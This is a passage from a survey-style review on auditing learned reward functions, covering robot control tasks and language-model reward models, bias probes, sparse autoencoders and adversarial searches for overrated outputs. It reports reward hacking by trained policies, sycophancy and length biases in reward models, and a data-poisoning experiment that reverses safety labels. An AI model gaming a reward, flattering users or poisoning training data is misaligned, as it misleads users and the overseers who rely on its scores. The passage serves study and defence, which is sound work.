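The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the failures weren't due to poor optimisation. On the reaching task, the bad policy had an average learned return of 45.0 and the good one 3.4, although their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. A scatter plot of held-out trajectories could have looked fine until someone added the bad policy's trajectories, which would have appeared as extreme outliers.

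The reaching policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and the saliency map showed a slight positive gradient for speed. This small gradient mattered because the policy could raise the speed far beyond its usual range. To illustrate with invented numbers, a gradient of 0.1 on a speed that can rise by 50 adds 5 points, while a gradient of 1 on a distance that can change by only 0.4 adds 0.4 points. An evaluator should therefore multiply each gradient by how far a policy could push that input.

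The true reward for reaching does not depend on speed, and removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. This didn't help with feeding, where the fault involved a relevant input. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. It therefore gave an even higher score for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

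Missing inputs also lowered performance. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the task could be done without this information, even though it was essential for learning the reward.

Noisy preferences made the policies worse while test accuracy stayed high. On the reward model's training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were even closer to the true reward in EPIC distance than those learned from clean labels. On the states that policies visited during training, they were farther from it.

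A policy can also learn the wrong feature when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents may learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

### Rewards built as decision trees

A developer can use a reward function that people can read instead of trying to explain a network. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learn a decision tree from preferences. Each branch tests whether one number, such as speed, is at least some threshold, and each leaf gives a reward. If a robot spends eight steps in a leaf worth 1 and two in a leaf worth −3, its total is 2, and anyone can trace the points to those leaves. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*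 (2023) applies such trees to flying and describes them as a compromise between linear rewards and neural networks.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, give each branch a small learned function that sends an input left or right with some probability, because thresholds on single pixels would reveal little about an image. To interpret a branch, they look at the images most and least likely to go left.

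Kalra and Brown first tested their tree on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree relied almost entirely on the pole's angle, so they could see that it had not learned the limit on the cart's position. Policies trained on the tree's reward earned at least 190 of 200 possible points from the usual starting position, but fewer than 9 when the cart started near the edge. A policy trained on the true reward averaged 172 there. An ordinary network had the same fault, but they could see it only after training a policy.

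In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks rather than the act of hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it gave no reward when the agent destroyed an enemy, apparently because the yellow flash that follows also appears when the agent loses a life. Policies trained on this reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired.

In these games, the readable trees scored lower than an ordinary network. With the best and worst quarters of the runs excluded, the best tree scored 29 in Breakout against the network's 49, and 95 in Beam Rider against 255. Those tree scores came from averaging the rewards of all the leaves, so no single path explains the result. Using only the most likely leaf provides such a path but lowered both scores. Deeper trees are also harder to read.

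Fitting a tree to a finished network avoids the loss of performance. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the network may have faults that the simplified copy doesn't reproduce.

### Comparing a trajectory with an alternative

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain a reward by comparing a trajectory with an alternative that gets a different reward. In their example, a car that drives straight gets a reward of 4, and one that swerves from the same starting point gets 2. A user might infer that the reward function penalises either swerving or approaching the other lane, and more pairs of trajectories could show which.

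The search favours pairs of short, realistic trajectories with similar behaviour, a large difference in reward, and a starting point where the choice of action matters. It also favours pairs unlike those already shown. Because the two trajectories can end in different states, shaping alone can make their rewards differ, so preprocessing might be useful here too.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a neural network instead of people. They trained the network on 800 pairs from a simulated rescue in a burning building, then used it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. Training on pairs from the search produced much better predictions than training on random pairs. The test covered only one learned reward, and the network received 46 hand-made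 features of each trajectory, which a person watching the screen would have to notice unaided.

### Whether explanations help people catch bad rewards

No study seems to have tested whether people catch more bad rewards when given a saliency map, a simplified plot, a reward tree or a counterfactual trajectory. In the work on saliency, preprocessing and image-based trees, the researchers who built the tools also interpreted the results, often knowing the true reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found some experiments on people's understanding of rewards, but none that compared a broad set of explanations across several tasks.

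In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward function that would produce the better policy. With only the reward functions to read, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When given a score for how well each reward function's ranking of trajectories matched a person's ranking, they averaged 93%. Adding a visual display raised the average to 95%. These results suggest that reading reward functions unaided is unreliable, and they support giving reviewers a good measurement.

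*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps people correct a reward. The method looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, such as the distance between a robot's arm and a laptop. Wide variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the distance or that they were concentrating on something else, so the robot says it is unsure about the distance and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The robot can ask only about features on its list, and the participants didn't have to find the fault in the reward themselves.

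In a direct test, reviewers would examine a mixture of sound rewards and rewards with planted faults, and only half the reviewers would see explanations. The test would need to count false alarms as well as faults caught, because saliency maps also highlight many differences that do not affect the policy.

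## Inspecting what language-model reward models respond to

An evaluator can plot the reward for every square of a grid, but a prompt has too many possible answers to plot them all. To find out what a language-model reward model responds to, an evaluator can change one attribute of an answer and compare the scores, or examine the network's internal activations.

### Changing one attribute of a response

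The cleanest way to change an answer is with a fixed template. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Correct answers outscored incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On mathematics questions, Skywork V2 Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. Training on such scores could teach a policy not to express uncertainty.

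Changing a response's length or tone usually requires rewriting it with a language model, which tends to change other things too. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points for a long answer and 0.8 for polished prose. If an evaluator asks for a shorter version of a long, clumsy answer and the rewriting model also polishes it, the score rises by 0.2 even though the reward model favors long answers.

| Version | Length | Prose | Score |
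|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | Clumsy | 3.0 |
| First rewrite | Short | Polished | 3.2 |
| Second rewrite | Long | Polished | 3.8 |

RATE, a method by Reber and others, rewrites the original long response into a short one, rewrites that back into a long one, and compares the two rewrites. Both are polished, so the effect of polish cancels, and the difference of 0.6 points is the true effect of length. Comparing the original with the short rewrite instead gives an effect of −0.2 points, which has the wrong sign because only the rewrite is polished.

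Double rewriting still gives a wrong result if the second rewrite polishes the prose further. It also can't separate changes that naturally go together. For example, a longer answer usually makes more claims, and the reward model may be responding to the claims rather than the length.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length with a single rewrite. They had a language model solve grade-school mathematics problems, then expand its correct solutions from 171 words to 477 on average. Four recent reward models chose the correct solution over a wrong one less often when the correct solution was long than when it was short. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution far more often when it was long. Awkward phrasing from the rewrite may explain part of the recent models' penalty, since only the long solutions were rewritten.

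Jiang and others explain individual decisions by rewriting one response in a pair along a named attribute and checking whether the reward model's preference flips. They call this contrastive explanation. Counting flips over many pairs gives a rough picture of which attributes the model is sensitive to, but the count also depends on how close the scores in each pair were. A change worth 0.5 points flips a pair with a gap of 0.3 but not one with a gap of 2.

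### What a probe can find

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. The evaluator collects responses with and without an attribute, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Fein and colleagues used an especially simple version:

p = (average activation with the attribute − average activation without it), scaled to length 1

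This gives a direction p in activation space. For a response with activation h, the dot product p · h measures how far the response lies along p.

MRMBench, a 2025 benchmark, probes reward models for six dimensions of preference: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In its tests, reward models often had trouble capturing several of these at once. A poor result suggests that the model's score does not reflect a dimension, because the score can hardly depend on information that the network lacks. A good result is weaker evidence that the score does reflect it, because most reward models start out as language models, which learn to recognise many attributes from ordinary text, whether or not the score later uses them.

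The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h + b. If the probe's direction p is at right angles to the weights w, moving h along p doesn't change the score, even if the probe identifies the attribute perfectly.

### Removing a direction

To test whether a direction affects the score, Fein and colleagues subtracted it from the activation:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

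When the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, removing a unit direction p from an activation h changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Removing the direction from every activation is therefore equivalent to removing it from the output weights, so the correction needs no retraining. The table shows how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one before and after removing the length direction.

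| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Removal closed most of the gap in three of the four recent models. DeBERTa dropped to about chance, which confirms that it had been choosing long solutions rather than correct ones.

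Removing an uncertainty direction cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. However, on mathematics questions that Skywork V2 Llama 8B got right, the removal also reduced how often the model scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one, from 100% to 59.9%. Results for position bias, a tendency to favour answers at certain places in a list, were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork V2 Llama 8B.

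When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They conclude that the method does no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounts for all of that gain, since no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

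Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. For the Allen Institute model on mathematics, removing an agreement direction raised its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions it had got wrong without a suggestion, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

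The direction seems to represent agreement in general, which is useful when the user is right. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. The classifiers' AUC, the chance of ranking a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for distinguishing long solutions from short ones was between 0.84 and 1.

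They also count a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to removal. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The evidence that this bias resists removal is weaker, because after they removed one style direction, a new classifier had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.62, not far above the 0.51 to 0.54 for position bias, which they count as removable.

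Fein and colleagues warn that correcting one bias can shift a reward model toward another, because surface features correlate with one another and with quality. After removing a direction, an evaluator should repeat the tests for other biases.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can find only an attribute that somebody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates instead. Networks seem to pack more concepts into a layer than it has activation values, so one value often plays a part in several concepts. The autoencoder tries to separate them:

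1. Run many texts through the network and record the activation x at one layer.
2. Use an encoder to turn x into a much longer list of feature strengths, and set all but the K largest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining strength by that feature's own direction and add the results, which gives an approximation of x.
4. Train the encoder and the directions to make the approximation as close as possible.
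5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a name.

Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something that recurs in the texts. Training doesn't use the features' names, which a language model usually supplies.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, were early to connect this method with human feedback. They studied small language models fine-tuned on feedback and did not study reward models. Their autoencoders penalised total feature strength instead of keeping only the K strongest features. In one task, the reward came from a list of words with known sentiment ratings. Probes on the autoencoder's output correctly predicted whether a word's rating was positive or negative 76% to 92% of the time, but barely captured the order of the ratings (rank correlation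 of 0.09 at best).

Marks and colleagues then switched off the features that GPT-4 had labelled as relevant to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. These features therefore somewhat influenced what two of the models wrote, but most of the reward didn't depend on them.

### Using safety features to choose training data

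Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied sparse autoencoders to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For each feature, they added up its activation over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative s, and kept 32 with the top rating.

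They tested the features by using them to sabotage training. For each comparison, they measured how much more strongly the preferred response activated the safe features, relative to the unsafe ones. They then reversed the labels of the comparisons with the highest values and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on the original RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the labels.

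| How they chose the labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the 32 features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Only the features led to comparisons whose reversal damaged safety without damaging chat. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%.

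The same method can clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest values raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger. Chance may explain part of the gain, since removing random comparisons left the smaller model's accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%.

The features' names are less convincing than the evidence that the features are useful. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing harmful or discriminatory content, but its s of 0.59 means it was more active in the preferred responses. It may respond to any mention of harm, including in refusals. Shi and colleagues title another feature "harmful or unsafe content" and list it as unsafe, although they explain that it activates on text about avoiding violence.

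### A score made of named features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the features part of the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers and passes the activation at the last token through a pretrained encoder. The score is then

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where z is the list of feature strengths and w the list of learned weights. Preference training adjusts the weights and the layers before the encoder, while the encoder stays fixed.

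After training, GPT-4o named each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature for calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, one for ethical considerations +0.00071, one for offensive language −0.00083 and one for harmful advice −0.00088. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model of the same generation, so making a reward score readable need not make it less accurate. With a randomly initialised encoder instead of the pretrained one, the benchmark result was 68.4.

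Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly moved for other responses. In SARM, a weight by design affects the score only where its feature is active, so the main doubt is whether the feature's name is right. One of the three published examples for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer further questions. Two of the three for "calculations and programming" contain a boxed final answer. Features that respond to polite endings and finished solutions could have received the same names.

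A full explanation of a score is also long, because up to 192 of 65,536 features can be active for one response in the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### Whether an honesty score measures honesty

Some developers choose which attributes a reward model will score before they train it. They collect separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, train one output, or *head*, to predict each rating, and combine the predictions in a weighted sum. ArmoRM, the public reward model that several experiments have used as a gold reward, has heads for attributes that include honesty and safety. Zhang and colleagues object that such ratings are expensive and subjective, and that each head is still opaque.

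An honesty head predicts the rating that annotators would give under the heading "honesty". If the annotators couldn't check the facts, they may have rated how careful the response sounded, and the head would learn to reward a careful tone. Honesty also differs from accuracy because it depends on whether a speaker believes what they say. A response can be false because the language model was mistaken, and the text alone often doesn't reveal this. A head that reads only the text can at best detect signs of dishonesty.

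An evaluator can test an honesty head with pairs of responses matched for tone and length. For example, one response might claim to have run some code when the assistant had no means of doing so, while the other admits that it hasn't run the code. A head that measures honesty should score the second one higher. The evaluator can also check whether the honesty head adds anything to the other heads. If the helpfulness head predicts nearly all the variation in the honesty scores, the evaluator can subtract the predicted part and see whether the remainder still separates honest responses from dishonest ones.

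### When a feature tracks something else

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* that a promising set of features failed the checks they ran. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. The two groups overlapped almost completely when compared on all 16,384 features, but formed clean clusters when compared on only the features that best distinguished them, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation).

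The high-reward solutions also differed from the low-reward ones in format and length, so these features may not be specific to good reasoning. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer had an AUC of 0.70. A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions.

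Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The figures better support a slightly weaker conclusion, that surface features of the text can explain much of the separation. The result for the three structural cues is uncertain (0.70 ± 0.20). The word-based classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer markers were deleted, so other differences in vocabulary must matter too.

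Choosing features and testing them on the same texts also inflates the result. If each of 16,384 useless features had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to separate the groups, about 16 would. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that passed the selection threshold.

Shi and colleagues also chose features by comparing preferred and rejected responses, so a similar confound could affect their reward models. To see how it works, suppose a feature has these average activations:

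| | Boxed answer | No boxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bad reasoning | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones have boxed answers, the feature's average value is 0.89 on good solutions and 0.58 on bad ones. Two thirds of this 0.31 difference comes from the boxed answers, even though the feature seems to detect good reasoning. Comparing only solutions with boxed answers reduces the difference to 0.1.

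### Showing that a feature causes the score

Balanced comparisons can show what a feature responds to, but showing that it affects the score requires changing the feature and leaving everything else alone. The sabotage experiment doesn't do this, because it involved training new reward models on altered data. Shi and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale by multiplying one feature linked to refusals by five. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 chat comparisons.

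This is good preliminary evidence that the feature raises scores mainly where safety is at issue. But multiplying a feature by five may produce activations that never occur naturally. The test would be more convincing with smaller multipliers and with a control that scales other features active on the same texts.

A stronger test combines a change to the text with a change to the activations. Suppose double rewriting produces two versions of a response that differ in one attribute, and the reward model scores them 4.0 and 3.0. The evaluator reruns the lower-scoring version with the feature set to the strength it had in the higher-scoring one. If the score rises to 3.9, the feature accounts for most of the attribute's effect, but if it rises only to 3.1, the effect depends mostly on other parts of the network. Rerunning the higher-scoring version with the feature strength from the lower-scoring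 one should lower its score by a similar amount.

The autoencoder's output only approximates the original activation, so replacing the activation with it can itself change the score. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the feature's direction multiplied by the change in the feature's strength.

A feature that does affect the reward model's score may still not matter for the policy, as the experiment with the hidden score display in Seaquest showed. An evaluator can check whether it matters by running best-of-n sampling, or training a small policy, with and without the feature.

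### Searching for biases and describing them in words

In 2026 researchers began to automate the search for biases worth testing. A language model can propose why some responses score surprisingly high or low, such as "prefers answers that end with an offer of further help". A program then has other responses rewritten to add or remove that attribute, measures the change in score, and requests better explanations. The result is a sentence a developer can understand without interpreting a numbered feature.

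Such a search tests many explanations, so some will look right by luck, as with features. Retesting them on new prompts would remove most of the false ones. People also need to judge the rewritten pairs, because a reward model that prefers answers with examples may just reflect what its users prefer. The search will also miss any bias that the language model fails to propose or can't describe, which might include a preference for its own style.

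*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2026) looks for readable descriptions in the preference data instead. If the same description fits both the labels and the reward model's scores, those labels are the likely source of the bias, and the developer can test this by changing them and retraining the model.

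## Searching for outputs that a reward model overrates

Accuracy tests and most searches for biases use existing responses. Optimisation can go beyond these because it moves a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. Pan and colleagues note that this takes the policy into regions where the reward model has to extrapolate from its training data.

As with the flattering non-answer, best-of-n sampling can pick out a rare error that random pairs mostly miss. If a reward model badly overrates one in 10,000 of a policy's responses, a test set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of containing no overrated responses, while best-of-10,000 sampling selects one 63% of the time.

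A larger test set doesn't help much. RewardBench 2 has about 7,500 responses to its 1,865 prompts. Even if the policy had written them all, there would be a 47% chance that none was overrated, and one mistake would lower accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. An evaluator therefore has to look for these errors deliberately. The methods below range from ones that ignore the reward model's scores to ones that use them at every token.

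### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces around punctuation and new variable names in code. Most of the edits change both responses in the same way, so the better response should still score higher. If the reward model now prefers the worse one, it has made an error, and no second judge is needed to confirm it. This conclusion is less certain for paraphrases, because a language model wrote them and people checked only a small number.

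All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, and some edits lowered it below chance. The table shows the average effect on a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves.

| Category | Original accuracy | After edits | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat with subtle differences | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
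| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

These losses are more worrying when the edit shouldn't make the task harder, as with a paraphrase, than when it does, as with putting the prompt into a letter-shift cipher. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format.

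Of the seven models that output a score, the one that was most accurate before the edits no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues expect edits designed for a particular model to do more damage. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same edits to test reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

An evaluator can also do the reverse and change an answer's substance while keeping its surface. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to plant one fault in each of 784 good answers about law, policy and compliance for a benchmark called RewardHackBench. The faults included invented authority and missing caveats, and the flawed answers were almost exactly as long as the originals. Law students supervised by attorneys then reviewed the pairs. On these pairs and 419 general ones from an older test, eight reward models preferred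 the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. One model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the fault was a missing caveat.

### Large pools of samples

Another method is to draw thousands of responses from the policy, sort them by score, and have people compare the highest-scoring ones with typical responses to the same prompts. People have to label only the top of the list. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one response of a kind that occurs once in 10,000. Any overrated response found this way is one the policy can produce.

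In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used Starling 7B, a public reward model, to score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a long upper tail. The experiment didn't check whether the top-scoring responses were bad, so it gives no error rate. Because sampling is a slow way to reach extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace and kept the changes that raised the score.

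### A policy trained to find errors

The maximum discrepancy competition looked for disagreements between reward models in a fixed pool of responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write such responses. If A is the reward model under test and B a second one, both with standardised scores, the policy's reward for response y to prompt x is

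A(x, y) − λB(x, y) if A(x, y) > T(x), and A(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the average score that A gives an ordinary model's responses to the prompt, and C is large enough that a response A scores below this threshold always gets a lower reward than one that meets it. The weight λ was 8 or more. With λ = 10, a response that A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8 gets a reward of −7, while one that A scores 0.2 and B scores −3 gets 30.2. Training therefore pushes the policy towards responses that A scores above average and B scores very low. A final filter keeps only responses with an unusually large gap between the two models' scores.

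Each part of the search design improved the results. In a test with a gold reward model, 93% of the outputs it found met a strict standard, which required an above-average score from A and a gold score far below average. That share fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on A and B, and zero without the threshold.

For public reward models, Bukharin and colleagues counted a success when the reward model preferred the policy's response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method produced them. Two language models judged 128 pairs in both orders. As a baseline, the table includes an ordinary policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

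| Reward model and method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B, trained search | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, overtrained policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, trained search | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overtrained policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron 340B, trained search | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B, overtrained policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |

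Skywork Gemma 27B, which had come first in the maximum discrepancy competition, failed on every pair that people judged. It gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward nonsense in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B could reward text without punctuation. Training the search policy took about 192 GPU-hours, as much as an ordinary policy training run.

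### Reward-guided decoding

A search can also use the reward model while writing a single response, without training a new policy for each reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a language model that tends to write bad responses because its training data had the preference labels reversed. At each step, the procedure takes this model's most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

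r(x, text so far plus the token) + α · log(probability of the token)

The first term raises the reward and the second keeps the text readable. For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a score of 1.0, and another has a probability of 0.1 and leads to a score of 1.8. The procedure picks the second token at α = 0.2 and the first at α = 1. The scores of unfinished responses are only a rough guide, because the reward model was trained to score complete ones.

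A response counts as an error if it is clearly bad but the reward model still scores it above the preferred response. The starting model is likely to produce bad responses, and Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether they were bad. On two safety datasets, guided decoding found overrated bad responses about as well as random edits or rewrites aimed at particular attributes did. It was better at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, which the simpler methods mostly missed. There is therefore little evidence that guided decoding beats simpler methods at finding overrated outputs, and no published work compares it with a trained search policy on the same reward model.

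### Whether finds transfer

Errors found in one reward model often don't appear in another. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on Skywork Gemma 27B transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. On RewardHackBench, a 3-billion-parameter model called GRM was good at marking down off-topic answers but usually scored answers higher when their caveats were removed. RM-Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was near chance on off-topic answers and better on removed caveats. Errors already found in other reward models are therefore a useful first test for a new one, but they can't replace a new search.

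An error also needs to recur across prompts to matter much, since a policy gains little from one that occurs on a single prompt. Liu and colleagues took pairs on which reward models had preferred the flawed answer and removed a direction for each kind of fault, much as Fein and colleagues did for length. On new pairs with the same kinds of fault, the models chose the good answer 21 points more often on average, so the errors of each kind must have had something in common. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for verbal descriptions of such patterns. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, it derived six likely ways to raise the score without improving the answer, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

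### Confirming an error without circularity

If a search selects outputs that reward model A scores much higher than reward model B, B's low scores can't also be used to confirm that A overrates them. Suppose that among the candidates, A overrates ten responses and B underrates ten others. A search for the largest disagreements will return all 20, and B's low score will seem to confirm each one, even though A overrates only ten of them.

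A language model that wasn't used in the search is a better judge, but it may share the reward model's errors. People confirmed 83% of the examples found against Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, which may be partly because both are Llama models. Llama 405B also had to prefer the ordinary response whichever response came first, so inconsistent judgments would lower its figure too. Judges can also report too many errors. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Skywork Gemma 27B by replacing words with synonyms, people confirmed 20% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 56% and Llama 405B 2%.

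*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one network, the policy, to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits. Because good responses can also score highly, the method treats a response as an exploit if it outscores the preferred response and its activations in the reward model differ from the preferred response's in an unusual direction. This is useful for sorting a long list of responses, but the activations come from the model being tested. If that model represents flattery and helpfulness in the same way, the auditor may miss the flattery.

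The safest way to confirm that an output is overrated is to use a label that existed before the search began. An evaluator can search only among answers that a program has marked wrong, or plant an error in a good answer, as RewardHackBench does. Where neither is possible, people should compare each output the search finds with an ordinary response, without knowing which is which and with the option to call them equal. They should also compare some pairs of ordinary responses, to show how often they report an error by chance. If people might share the reward model's fault, such as favoring a confident tone, they should check the facts before choosing.

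### Whether a policy would ever produce these outputs

Many overrated outputs may be so improbable that no policy will produce them, which would make the error harmless. The best output from Kwa and colleagues' gradient search supports this. Its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, equivalent to a chance of roughly 1 in 24,000 for each token. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model and would score less than 0.03 points higher on average. With the same divergence, a policy could instead write only responses from the top 1 in 630,000 of the original model's.

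The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a general threshold. If all other responses score about the same, an overrated kind of response with original probability q makes up half the output once its advantage in score reaches about

β · ln(1/q)

With β = 0.05, this is 67 points for the response found by gradient search but only 0.46 points for a response that occurs once in 10,000. A response found in a large pool is therefore much harder to dismiss. The probability used here should cover the whole kind of response, such as "repeats the prompt", because any particular long text is very improbable.

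The KL penalty protects less if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. Suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 but is no better than average. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points for a KL divergence of about 0.08, and the penalty at β = 0.05 is only 0.004 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality. They found no clear sign of such tails in the two reward models they examined, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous.

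Experiments with trained policies also weaken the objection. Bukharin and colleagues' search policy began as an ordinary Llama model and learned to produce the overrated outputs in one training run. That run was designed to find errors, so it doesn't show that normal training would find the same ones. People also confirmed errors in 18% to 24% of pairs from the overtrained ordinary policies, but in the experiment with a gold reward model, many of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

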